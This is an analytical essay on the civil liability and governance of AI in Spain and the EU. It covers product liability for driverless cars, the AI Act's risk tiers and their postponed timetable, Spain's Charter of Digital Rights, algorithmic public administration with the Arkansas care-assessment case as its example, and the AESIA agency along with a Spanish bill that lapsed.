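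Under the 1985 directive, she would sue the carmaker and have to prove her injury, a defect in the car and a causal link between them. She would not have to prove carelessness. A product is defective if it is less safe than people are entitled to expect, and people expect a taxi not to hit them on a crossing. But the carmaker could argue that she moved suddenly and made the accident unavoidable, and it holds the data that might prove otherwise.

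In its defence, the carmaker could also argue that the defect probably did not exist when it put the car into circulation, since the update came later. Or it could use the development-risk defence, which applies if scientific and technical knowledge at the time did not allow anyone to discover the defect. This defence could cover the kind of unforeseeable behaviour that worries Barrio. If the pedestrian sued the software company instead, she might first have to argue that software is a product.

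The European Union's *Directiva (UE) 2024/2853* (2024) replaces the 1985 directive and settles that argument by counting software as a product. It also requires courts to consider a product's ability to keep learning when they judge whether it is defective. According to its preamble, a manufacturer that designs a product able to develop unexpected behaviour should remain liable for the harm that behaviour causes. The late update would no longer protect the carmaker, because a manufacturer stays liable for defects in updates under its control.

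The pedestrian would still have to prove injury, defect and causation, but the directive makes this easier in several ways:

- If she presents a plausible claim, the court can order the carmaker to disclose relevant evidence. If it refuses, the court presumes that the car was defective.
- The court also presumes a defect if she shows that the car broke mandatory safety rules meant to prevent this kind of harm, or that an obvious malfunction in ordinary use injured her.
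- If the car was defective and her injury is typical of that defect, the court presumes causation.
- If the technology makes proof excessively difficult even after disclosure, she need only show that a defect, a causal link or both are likely.

The carmaker can rebut any of these presumptions, and it keeps the development-risk defence unless national law removes it.

Finally, suppose that the taxi were a registered and insured electronic person, as Barrio proposes. The pedestrian would look up its number and claim against the taxi or its insurer, but Barrio doesn't say what she would have to prove. She could hardly prove that the taxi was careless, since Barrio himself treats due care as a human concept. If she had to prove only that the taxi injured her, she would have a very strong claim. But its strength would come from the strict rule, which legislators could apply to the ride-hailing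 company instead.

This pedestrian would probably benefit most from an amendment to the special traffic law that made the owner or operator of a driverless vehicle liable as if they were its driver. She could then claim from the company's insurer without proving a defect. The insurer could use the 2024 directive's ideas on disclosure when it pursued the carmaker, and it can pay for experts much more easily than she can.

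### What the EU adopted and what it dropped

In *Cuestiones actuales*, Barrio reported that two proposals meant to complement the EU AI Act had stalled after the European elections of June 2024. One was the new product liability directive, which the EU published that November. He added a footnote about it before the article went to print. The directive includes much of the wider product liability he had asked for.

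The new EU product liability directive has not yet helped anyone in Spain. Inese's *La nueva Directiva de Responsabilidad por los Productos Defectuosos de la UE* explains that member states have until 9 December 2026 to transpose it (write it into national law). Carrasco Perera (2024), a civil-law professor, notes that Spain must amend articles 128 to 146 of its consumer law. *Liability for defective products* (2025) proposed how to do so. On 30 November 2026, nine days before the deadline, Spain had still not transposed the directive, according to Europa Press' *Fundación CEFI apuesta por implantar la exoneración de responsabilidad* (2026).

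A delay would matter to the pedestrian because she generally can't enforce an untransposed directive against a private company. A Spanish court would have to interpret existing law in line with the directive as far as possible, but it could not rewrite the law. Carrasco Perera points out that even after transposition, the 1985 directive will continue to govern products that reached the market before 9 December 2026. Many of the cars now on Spanish roads will therefore stay under the old rules for as long as they last.

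The other proposal, the AI liability directive, would have left national fault rules in place but made it easier to prove fault and causation when an AI system caused harm. Courts could have ordered the disclosure of evidence and, once the claimant had shown fault, presumed a causal link. Pedro José López Mas, writing in the volume by Moreno Martínez and Femenía López, criticised its "evident dysfunctions" for automated driving. In 2025 the Commission abandoned the proposal, saying it foresaw no agreement.

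This does little harm to the pedestrian, who can use the product liability directive because she has a physical injury. It is worse for people whose losses that directive doesn't cover, such as a job applicant rejected by a biased program. They may have claims under discrimination or data protection law, but if they have to rely on the general rules of fault, they face the difficulties Barrio describes without the help the Commission had proposed.

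### The case for keeping fault

The lawyer Suarez Puga, in *¿Regular para innovar?*, would make developers pay only if they acted intentionally or with gross negligence in designing or monitoring a system. Their conduct would be judged by the state of the art. He argues that generative AI models make predictions about the world, and that any predictive model is sometimes wrong. People who use one to replace or supplement human work should therefore generally bear the risk of error, though he allows for exceptions, depending for instance on whether they paid for the system. He also argues that competition will drive out developers whose models make too many mistakes.

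Barrio Andrés also worries that AI companies could pay twice, first to comply with the AI Act's preventive duties and then in damages if their products injure someone. A company that complies can still be liable, and avoids only the presumption of defect that follows from breaking safety rules. These costs are hardest for new companies to bear, so they may protect established ones from competition.

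This is a reasonable position for a business that buys a forecasting program, knows that it makes errors and can negotiate the price. It works less well for the pedestrian, who bought nothing and accepted no risk. Suárez Puga also says that a developer's first and only duty is to avoid harming third parties, which fits poorly with excusing developers for ordinary carelessness. He could reply that the taxi company is the user and should pay her. That might work if the company has to pay without proof of fault. Otherwise she would again have to prove fault under the Civil Code.

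At the event Europa Press reported on, Óscar Guinea of the think tank ECIPE said that stricter rules could raise insurance premiums by about 40 per cent and reduce Europe's GDP by 0.1 to 0.2 per cent. The lawyers behind the report presented there feared that the directive's presumptions would in practice reverse the burden of proof, and asked for safeguards in the Spanish law. They were discussing medicines, which regulators examine before sale, and the pharmaceutical industry has an interest in the outcome. Spain also has little room to weaken the presumptions because, as Carrasco Perera points out, the directive is a maximum harmonisation, which bars countries from departing from its rules unless it lets them.

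The fall in GDP would be a real loss if the estimate is right. The rise in premiums is harder to interpret, because part of it would cover injuries that victims now pay for themselves.

The best argument for requiring proof of fault is that driverless cars may prove safer than human drivers, in which case liability costs that delayed their adoption would lead to more deaths. But a safer car also causes fewer accidents, which lowers its liability costs. In Spain, human drivers already have to pay for most injuries they cause without proof of fault, so requiring such proof only for driverless cars would favour those cars even if they were less safe.

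## The EU AI Act and AI governance in Spain

Liability law deals with harm after it has happened. The EU AI Act tries to prevent harm by setting duties for companies and public bodies before they sell or use an AI system, and it contains no rules on compensation. The duties depend on how much risk a system poses. There are four levels:

- **Prohibited:** systems that manipulate people through subliminal techniques, exploit the vulnerabilities of a group, or score people on their social behaviour in ways that lead to unfair treatment.
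- **High risk:** systems for sensitive uses such as recruitment, exams, credit scoring, border control and access to public benefits. This level also covers AI safety components in products, such as lifts, that an independent body must check before sale.
- **Limited risk:** systems that people might mistake for a human being or whose output they might take for real. Users of a chatbot, for example, must know that they are talking to a machine.
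- **Minimal risk:** everything else, such as spam filters, with almost no duties.

General-purpose models, which power chatbots and many other products, have separate rules.

*Comentarios al Reglamento Europeo de Inteligencia Artificial* (Barrio Andrés, 2024), an article-by-article commentary that Barrio directed, points out that most of the regulatory burden falls on high-risk systems. The provider of such a system must manage its risks throughout its life, check the quality of its training data and make human oversight possible. The system must also log events automatically. This is close to the black box Barrio had wanted for robots and AI systems, though the Act requires it only for high-risk systems.

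### Barrio's reading of the Act

Barrio treats the Act as a horizontal law, meaning that it applies across sectors. In *Novedades en la tramitación del próximo Reglamento europeo de inteligencia artificial* (Barrio Andrés, 2023), a paper for the Real Instituto Elcano, he observes that companies use AI to trade shares, select staff and answer customers, and that the legal problems differ greatly from one use to the next. Sorting systems by risk allows a single law to cover them all and still regulate a spam filter differently from a police database.

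*Las nuevas coordenadas del Derecho digital europeo* (Barrio Andrés, 2024) places the Act in a wider body of European digital law based on risk. The other main parts are the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the Digital Services Act and the NIS2 directive on cybersecurity. These laws require a company to assess its risks first to find out what it must do, whereas under older rules it either complied or didn't. Barrio Andrés also wrote a chapter on the Act for *Avances en el desarrollo de la inteligencia artificial*, a collective volume published by Marcial Pons.

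Barrio distinguishes two ways of regulating by risk. The GDPR works from the bottom up, leaving most of the assessment to the company, while the AI Act works from the top down. For example, a company that wants software to rank job applicants must judge for itself under the GDPR whether its use of their data is likely to create a high risk, whereas the AI Act already classes recruitment software as high-risk, with narrow exceptions. Barrio approves of this change and calls it more democratic because the legislator decides.

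The change is smaller than he suggests. The company still has to identify the dangers of its own software and decide what to do about them, and for most of the listed uses it also certifies its own compliance. Luis Míguez Macho and Marcos Torres Carlos discuss the high-risk requirements in *El Reglamento Europeo de Inteligencia Artificial*, the shorter of the two books Barrio edited in 2024. According to Kubica (2024), in *Book review of Moisés Barrio Andrés (dir.)*, they broadly approve of the requirements but find it unclear when an outside body must carry out the assessment.

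### Praise and criticism

In the 2023 paper, Barrio called the future Act prudent, considered and proportionate. He was writing about the version the European Parliament had adopted that June, which he welcomed for its six principles for all AI systems, including human oversight and transparency. That version also added rules for the models behind ChatGPT and its rivals, and a right to complain to a supervisory authority.

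The final Act protects people less than Parliament wanted in some respects. Parliament wanted to ban all live facial recognition in public places, as well as emotion recognition by police and border guards. The Act lets police use live facial recognition in certain serious cases, and it bans emotion recognition only at work and in education. Barrio's praise for the balance struck in 2023 therefore doesn't automatically apply to the law as adopted.

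In 2023, Barrio Andrés mainly criticised the plans for enforcement. The Commission, the Council and Parliament had each proposed a system of public supervision, but he thought none had committed to it enough to guarantee its success. Negotiators were arguing about which AI systems to ban and paying little attention to who would enforce the bans. He also noted that the role of civil liability was still undecided.

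In his chapter of the shorter 2024 book, Barrio discusses the Act's definition of an AI system as a machine-based system "designed to operate with varying levels of autonomy". According to Kubica, he objects that nobody can tell how much autonomy is enough, and that the word "designed" could make whether a system counts as AI depend on its creator's intent instead of what the system does. He prefers the OECD's definition, which is based on how a system works in practice.

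The first objection is sound. The Commission's February 2025 guidelines on the definition require only some degree of independence from human involvement, which is a very low threshold. But Barrio's own proposal for electronic persons has the same gap. The point about intention matters less in practice, because a supervisor can usually infer a system's purpose from what it does.

Kubica, who teaches civil law at the Complutense, mostly summarises the book and recommends it warmly. The sharpest criticism she reports comes from another contributor, Margarita Castilla Barea, who finds the Act repetitive and poorly organised and thinks legislators should have spent more time on it.

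### Whether the Act burdens innovation

Barrio concedes in *Las nuevas coordenadas* that the new digital laws have increased the compliance burden on companies and public bodies. He also says their interaction creates considerable legal uncertainty, since each applies "without prejudice" to the others. But he denies that more regulation always means less innovation. Europe had almost no substantial technology regulation when Google and Facebook started, in 1998 and 2004, and it produced no comparable companies. European AI start-ups were also behind their American and Chinese competitors before the AI Act existed.

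This shows that Europe's weakness has other causes, but the new duties could still be harmful, because a start-up with little capital and a fragmented market may be least able to pay for compliance. Barrio cites Europe's fibre and 5G coverage as a positive example and credits it to telecoms regulation. But much of that regulation made dominant operators open their networks to competitors, whereas the AI Act requires newcomers to document and test their products.

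Barrio Andrés also defends the new laws as proportionate because they are asymmetric, with the heaviest duties falling on the largest platforms. That is true of the Digital Services Act and the Digital Markets Act, the two laws he cites. The AI Act, however, classifies systems as high-risk based on their purpose, so recruitment software is high-risk whether it is sold by a company of ten people or a very large one, although the Act makes some concessions to small firms.

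The economist Judith Arnal gives more weight to the burden of regulation. In *La propuesta de la Comisión Europea para la simplificación de la normativa* (Arnal, 2026), she describes a regulatory paradox in which the EU has built the world's most ambitious and complex set of digital rules in less than a decade. She regards the Commission's plan to simplify them as a first correction and wants more to follow.

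Other critics worry about rights. The commentary on Article 8 in *Comentarios* describes a planned EU database of fingerprints and facial images of more than 400 million people from outside the Schengen area. Activists, politicians and technologists objected that such tools can discriminate and treat people as criminals. The 2024 Act gave large EU border and police databases until the end of 2030 to comply, far longer than it gave most private companies. This longer deadline is hard to reconcile with the Act's ranking of systems by their danger to people.

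Barrio expects the Act to have influence well beyond Europe. He relies on what the law professor Anu Bradford calls the Brussels effect. Companies that must follow EU rules to sell there often find it easier to follow them everywhere, and other countries copy the rules. The GDPR spread in both ways. The AI Act also covers foreign companies whose systems produce output that people use in the EU. It is much less certain whether other countries will copy the Act, particularly now that the EU has postponed its most important part.

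### What applies in December 2026

The original prohibitions have applied since February 2025 and the duties for general-purpose models since August 2025. The high-risk duties were due to follow in August 2026 and August 2027. In November 2025, the Commission's *Propuesta de Reglamento del Parlamento Europeo y del Consejo* (Comisión Europea, 2025), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, proposed changing this timetable. The resulting Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 came into force on 27 July 2026, according to the law firm ECIJA's *El Parlamento Europeo y el Consejo aprueban el Ómnibus digital sobre IA* (2026).

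Most of the Act now applies, some of it since 2 August 2026 and some only since 2 December, but the high-risk duties do not yet apply. ECIJA's *El Consejo da luz verde al Ómnibus Digital sobre IA* (2026) gives their new start dates as 2 December 2027 for the listed uses, such as recruitment and benefits, and 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. The Digital Omnibus amendment also bans "nudifier" applications, which make fake nude images of people, and systems that produce child sexual abuse material.

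ECIJA says that the amendment leaves the risk-based approach intact. The risk categories do remain, but the one that carries most of the obligations will have no practical effect for at least another year. Barrio does not appear to have commented on the postponement. Readers of his two 2024 books will need to check the dates in them against the new regulation.

### The Charter of Digital Rights

Spain set out principles for AI three years before the EU passed its AI Act. The government adopted the Charter of Digital Rights on 14 July 2021. Its section on AI calls for systems centred on people and their dignity, and for transparency, human oversight and protection from discrimination. Under the Charter, people may ask for a human to intervene in automated decisions that affect them, and may challenge those decisions. People dealing with public bodies also have a right to reasons in ordinary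 language, and discretionary decisions are reserved for humans unless legislation provides otherwise.

In *Las nuevas coordenadas*, Barrio says that Spain's Charter of Digital Rights is not a legal norm but a guide for policymakers and a frame of reference for companies. A person refused a benefit by a computer therefore can't win a case on the Charter alone and would have to rely on binding law, such as the GDPR's limits on automated decisions or the duty of Spanish public bodies to give reasons. Barrio notes that the EU's declaration on digital rights of December 2022 followed the Charter's example. He covered the wider subject in a 2023 book, *Los derechos digitales y su regulación en España, la Unión Europea e Iberoamérica*.

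### The algorithmic state under the rule of law

Barrio had already asked what public bodies owe the people whose cases they automate. In *Retos y desafíos del Estado algorítmico de Derecho* (Barrio Andrés, 2020), he proposed an "algorithmic state under the rule of law", which would adopt automated tools only where they strengthen the foundations of a democratic state's legitimacy. Martínez Cristóbal uses "algorithmic state" alone to describe an administration in which technology shapes, and often predetermines, the final decision, whereas Barrio's term sets a standard that such an administration ought to meet.

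Barrio lists its technological elements as the internet, cloud computing, digital platforms for public services, big data, automation through AI, blockchain registers and 5G networks. González de Zárate Lorente (2026) repeats the list in *Novas tecnoloxías e parlamentos*. The list is the least useful part of the idea, since a public body can treat people unlawfully using technology as simple as a spreadsheet. Barrio's choice to include simple systems of rules and decision trees as well as machine learning is more important.

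His main example comes from Arkansas, where until 2016 a nurse visited disabled people at home to assess how much care they needed. The state's Department of Human Services then replaced these assessments with an algorithm, hoping to save money. The algorithm sorted people into levels that set their weekly hours of care, and nobody could change levels even if their needs changed. It recorded a person whose foot had been amputated as having no foot problems, and gave someone with quadriplegia, dementia and schizophrenia the same care as someone with quadriplegia alone. Neither the officials nor the contractor could fix the algorithm.

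Under Barrio's standards, the department would have had to verify and certify the system before buying it, which would probably have exposed the error about amputees. It would also have had to check the data, test for bias and keep evaluating the system once it was in use. The person whose hours were cut would have received reasons and had a workable way to appeal. Barrio also wants legislators to settle when the public may see the source code. He thinks data protection law is not enough, because its purpose is to control the processing of personal data, not the exercise of public power.

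Barrio reports that Germany's law on administrative procedure keeps algorithms out of decisions that involve discretion. He doesn't want such a ban, and argues that better tools should lead citizens to expect more of the state. The German rule has the advantage of clarity. Barrio's test is whether a tool improves or undermines the rule of law. Somebody has to apply that test before the harm is done, and he doesn't say who.

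The lawsuit also gives less support to his call for new principles than he suggests. Barrio writes that a federal judge permanently stopped the system, but the judgment he cites comes from the Arkansas Supreme Court. That court upheld a temporary order against the department because it found that the department had probably failed to give the public proper notice of the change, which ordinary administrative law already required.

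Spanish jurists disagree about whether a similar argument would work in Spain. Andrés Boix Palop argues that algorithms used by public bodies are a source of law, which would subject them to the safeguards that apply to regulations. Alejandro Huergo Lora and González de Zárate Lorente reject this, though the latter insists that people must be able to learn what data and code are used to make a decision. In September 2025 Spain's Supreme Court ordered the government to give the Civio foundation access to the source code of BOSCO, a program that checks who qualifies for discounted electricity.

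The AI Act will only partly help people in the Arkansas claimants' position. It classes systems that decide on public benefits as high-risk, but the duties for high-risk systems now start in December 2027. It also excludes systems that only carry out rules written entirely by people, so it might not apply at all to a tool like the one in Arkansas, which Barrio's broader concept would cover.

### AESIA and the bill that lapsed

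Spain created a supervisor for AI, AESIA, before the EU required one. A royal decree published by BOE (2023), the official gazette, approved the agency's statute and placed its headquarters in A Coruña. Barrio's only documented comment on the agency is a parenthetical remark in the 2023 paper that Spain was completing its creation. He does not appear to have published anything on the later bill.

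El Plural's *España tiene un inspector de la IA con poder para multar* (2026) probably overstates AESIA's position when it reports that the agency has had full power since August 2025 to impose fines of up to €35 million. The Act sets that maximum for prohibited practices, or 7 per cent of worldwide turnover for companies if that is higher. But it leaves each member state to write its own rules on penalties, and the Spanish law that was to adapt the country's legal system to the Act never passed.

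The government approved that bill on 26 May 2026 and sent it to Congress (Ministerio para la Transformación Digital y de la Función Pública, 2026). The bill included an inventory of the AI systems that central government uses in administrative procedures, and rules for sandboxes, where companies test systems under supervision. La Moncloa's *Buen uso y gobernanza de la IA* (2026) presented AESIA as an arbiter among existing authorities. The data protection agency would cover migration and identification, the judiciary's governing council the courts, and financial regulators their own markets. Public administration would also have an AI delegate.

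Deputies had until 30 June to propose amendments to the bill, according to Congreso de los Diputados' *Proyecto de Ley Orgánica para el buen uso y la gobernanza* (2026). On 5 October, Pedro Sánchez called an early general election for 29 November, and the bill lapsed with the rest of the government's unfinished legislation, as Caballero (2026) reported in *Presupuestos, asilo o Estatuto Marco sanitario*. The AI Act still applies in Spain, because an EU regulation needs no national law to take effect. But Spain lacks the national structure to support it, and Barrio had warned in 2023 that the Act's success would depend on a well-designed structure for enforcing it.

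AESIA has presented itself as a partner to business. Its director, Alberto Gago, said in October that regulation should become a competitive advantage and not a barrier to innovation, according to Código Cero's *A AESIA alíase coas empresas para converter a IA nun motor* (2026). A month earlier, in Europa Press' *El director de la Aesia rechaza que la IA esté "desbocada"* (2026), he had denied that AI was out of control and called for more transparency and responsibility. Barrio similarly suggests that well-advised companies can use EU rules strategically, for instance by placing their data centres in Europe. AESIA has more reason than Barrio to be careful with this message, because it may one day have to fine the same companies.

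The lapsed bill would also have strengthened the secrecy of the algorithms the tax agency uses against fraud, as Javier Martín Fernández points out in *El [mal] uso de los algoritmos por la Administración tributaria* (El Derecho, 2026). The agency says that AI doesn't select taxpayers for inspection, but it doesn't count systems that follow human-written rules as AI. Martín Fernández replies that such a system can be just as opaque and biased as one that learns. He accepts that the agency must hide its exact thresholds, since fraudsters would otherwise work around them. But he objects to secrecy so broad that taxpayers can't find out which data the system used or how far it influenced the decision to inspect them.

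Spain's association of tax advisers proposed an amendment that would give taxpayers understandable information about the system's logic whenever it influences a tax decision. This would come close to what Barrio asked of public bodies in 2020, while still letting the agency keep its thresholds secret. If the next government revives the bill, it could adopt that amendment as well.
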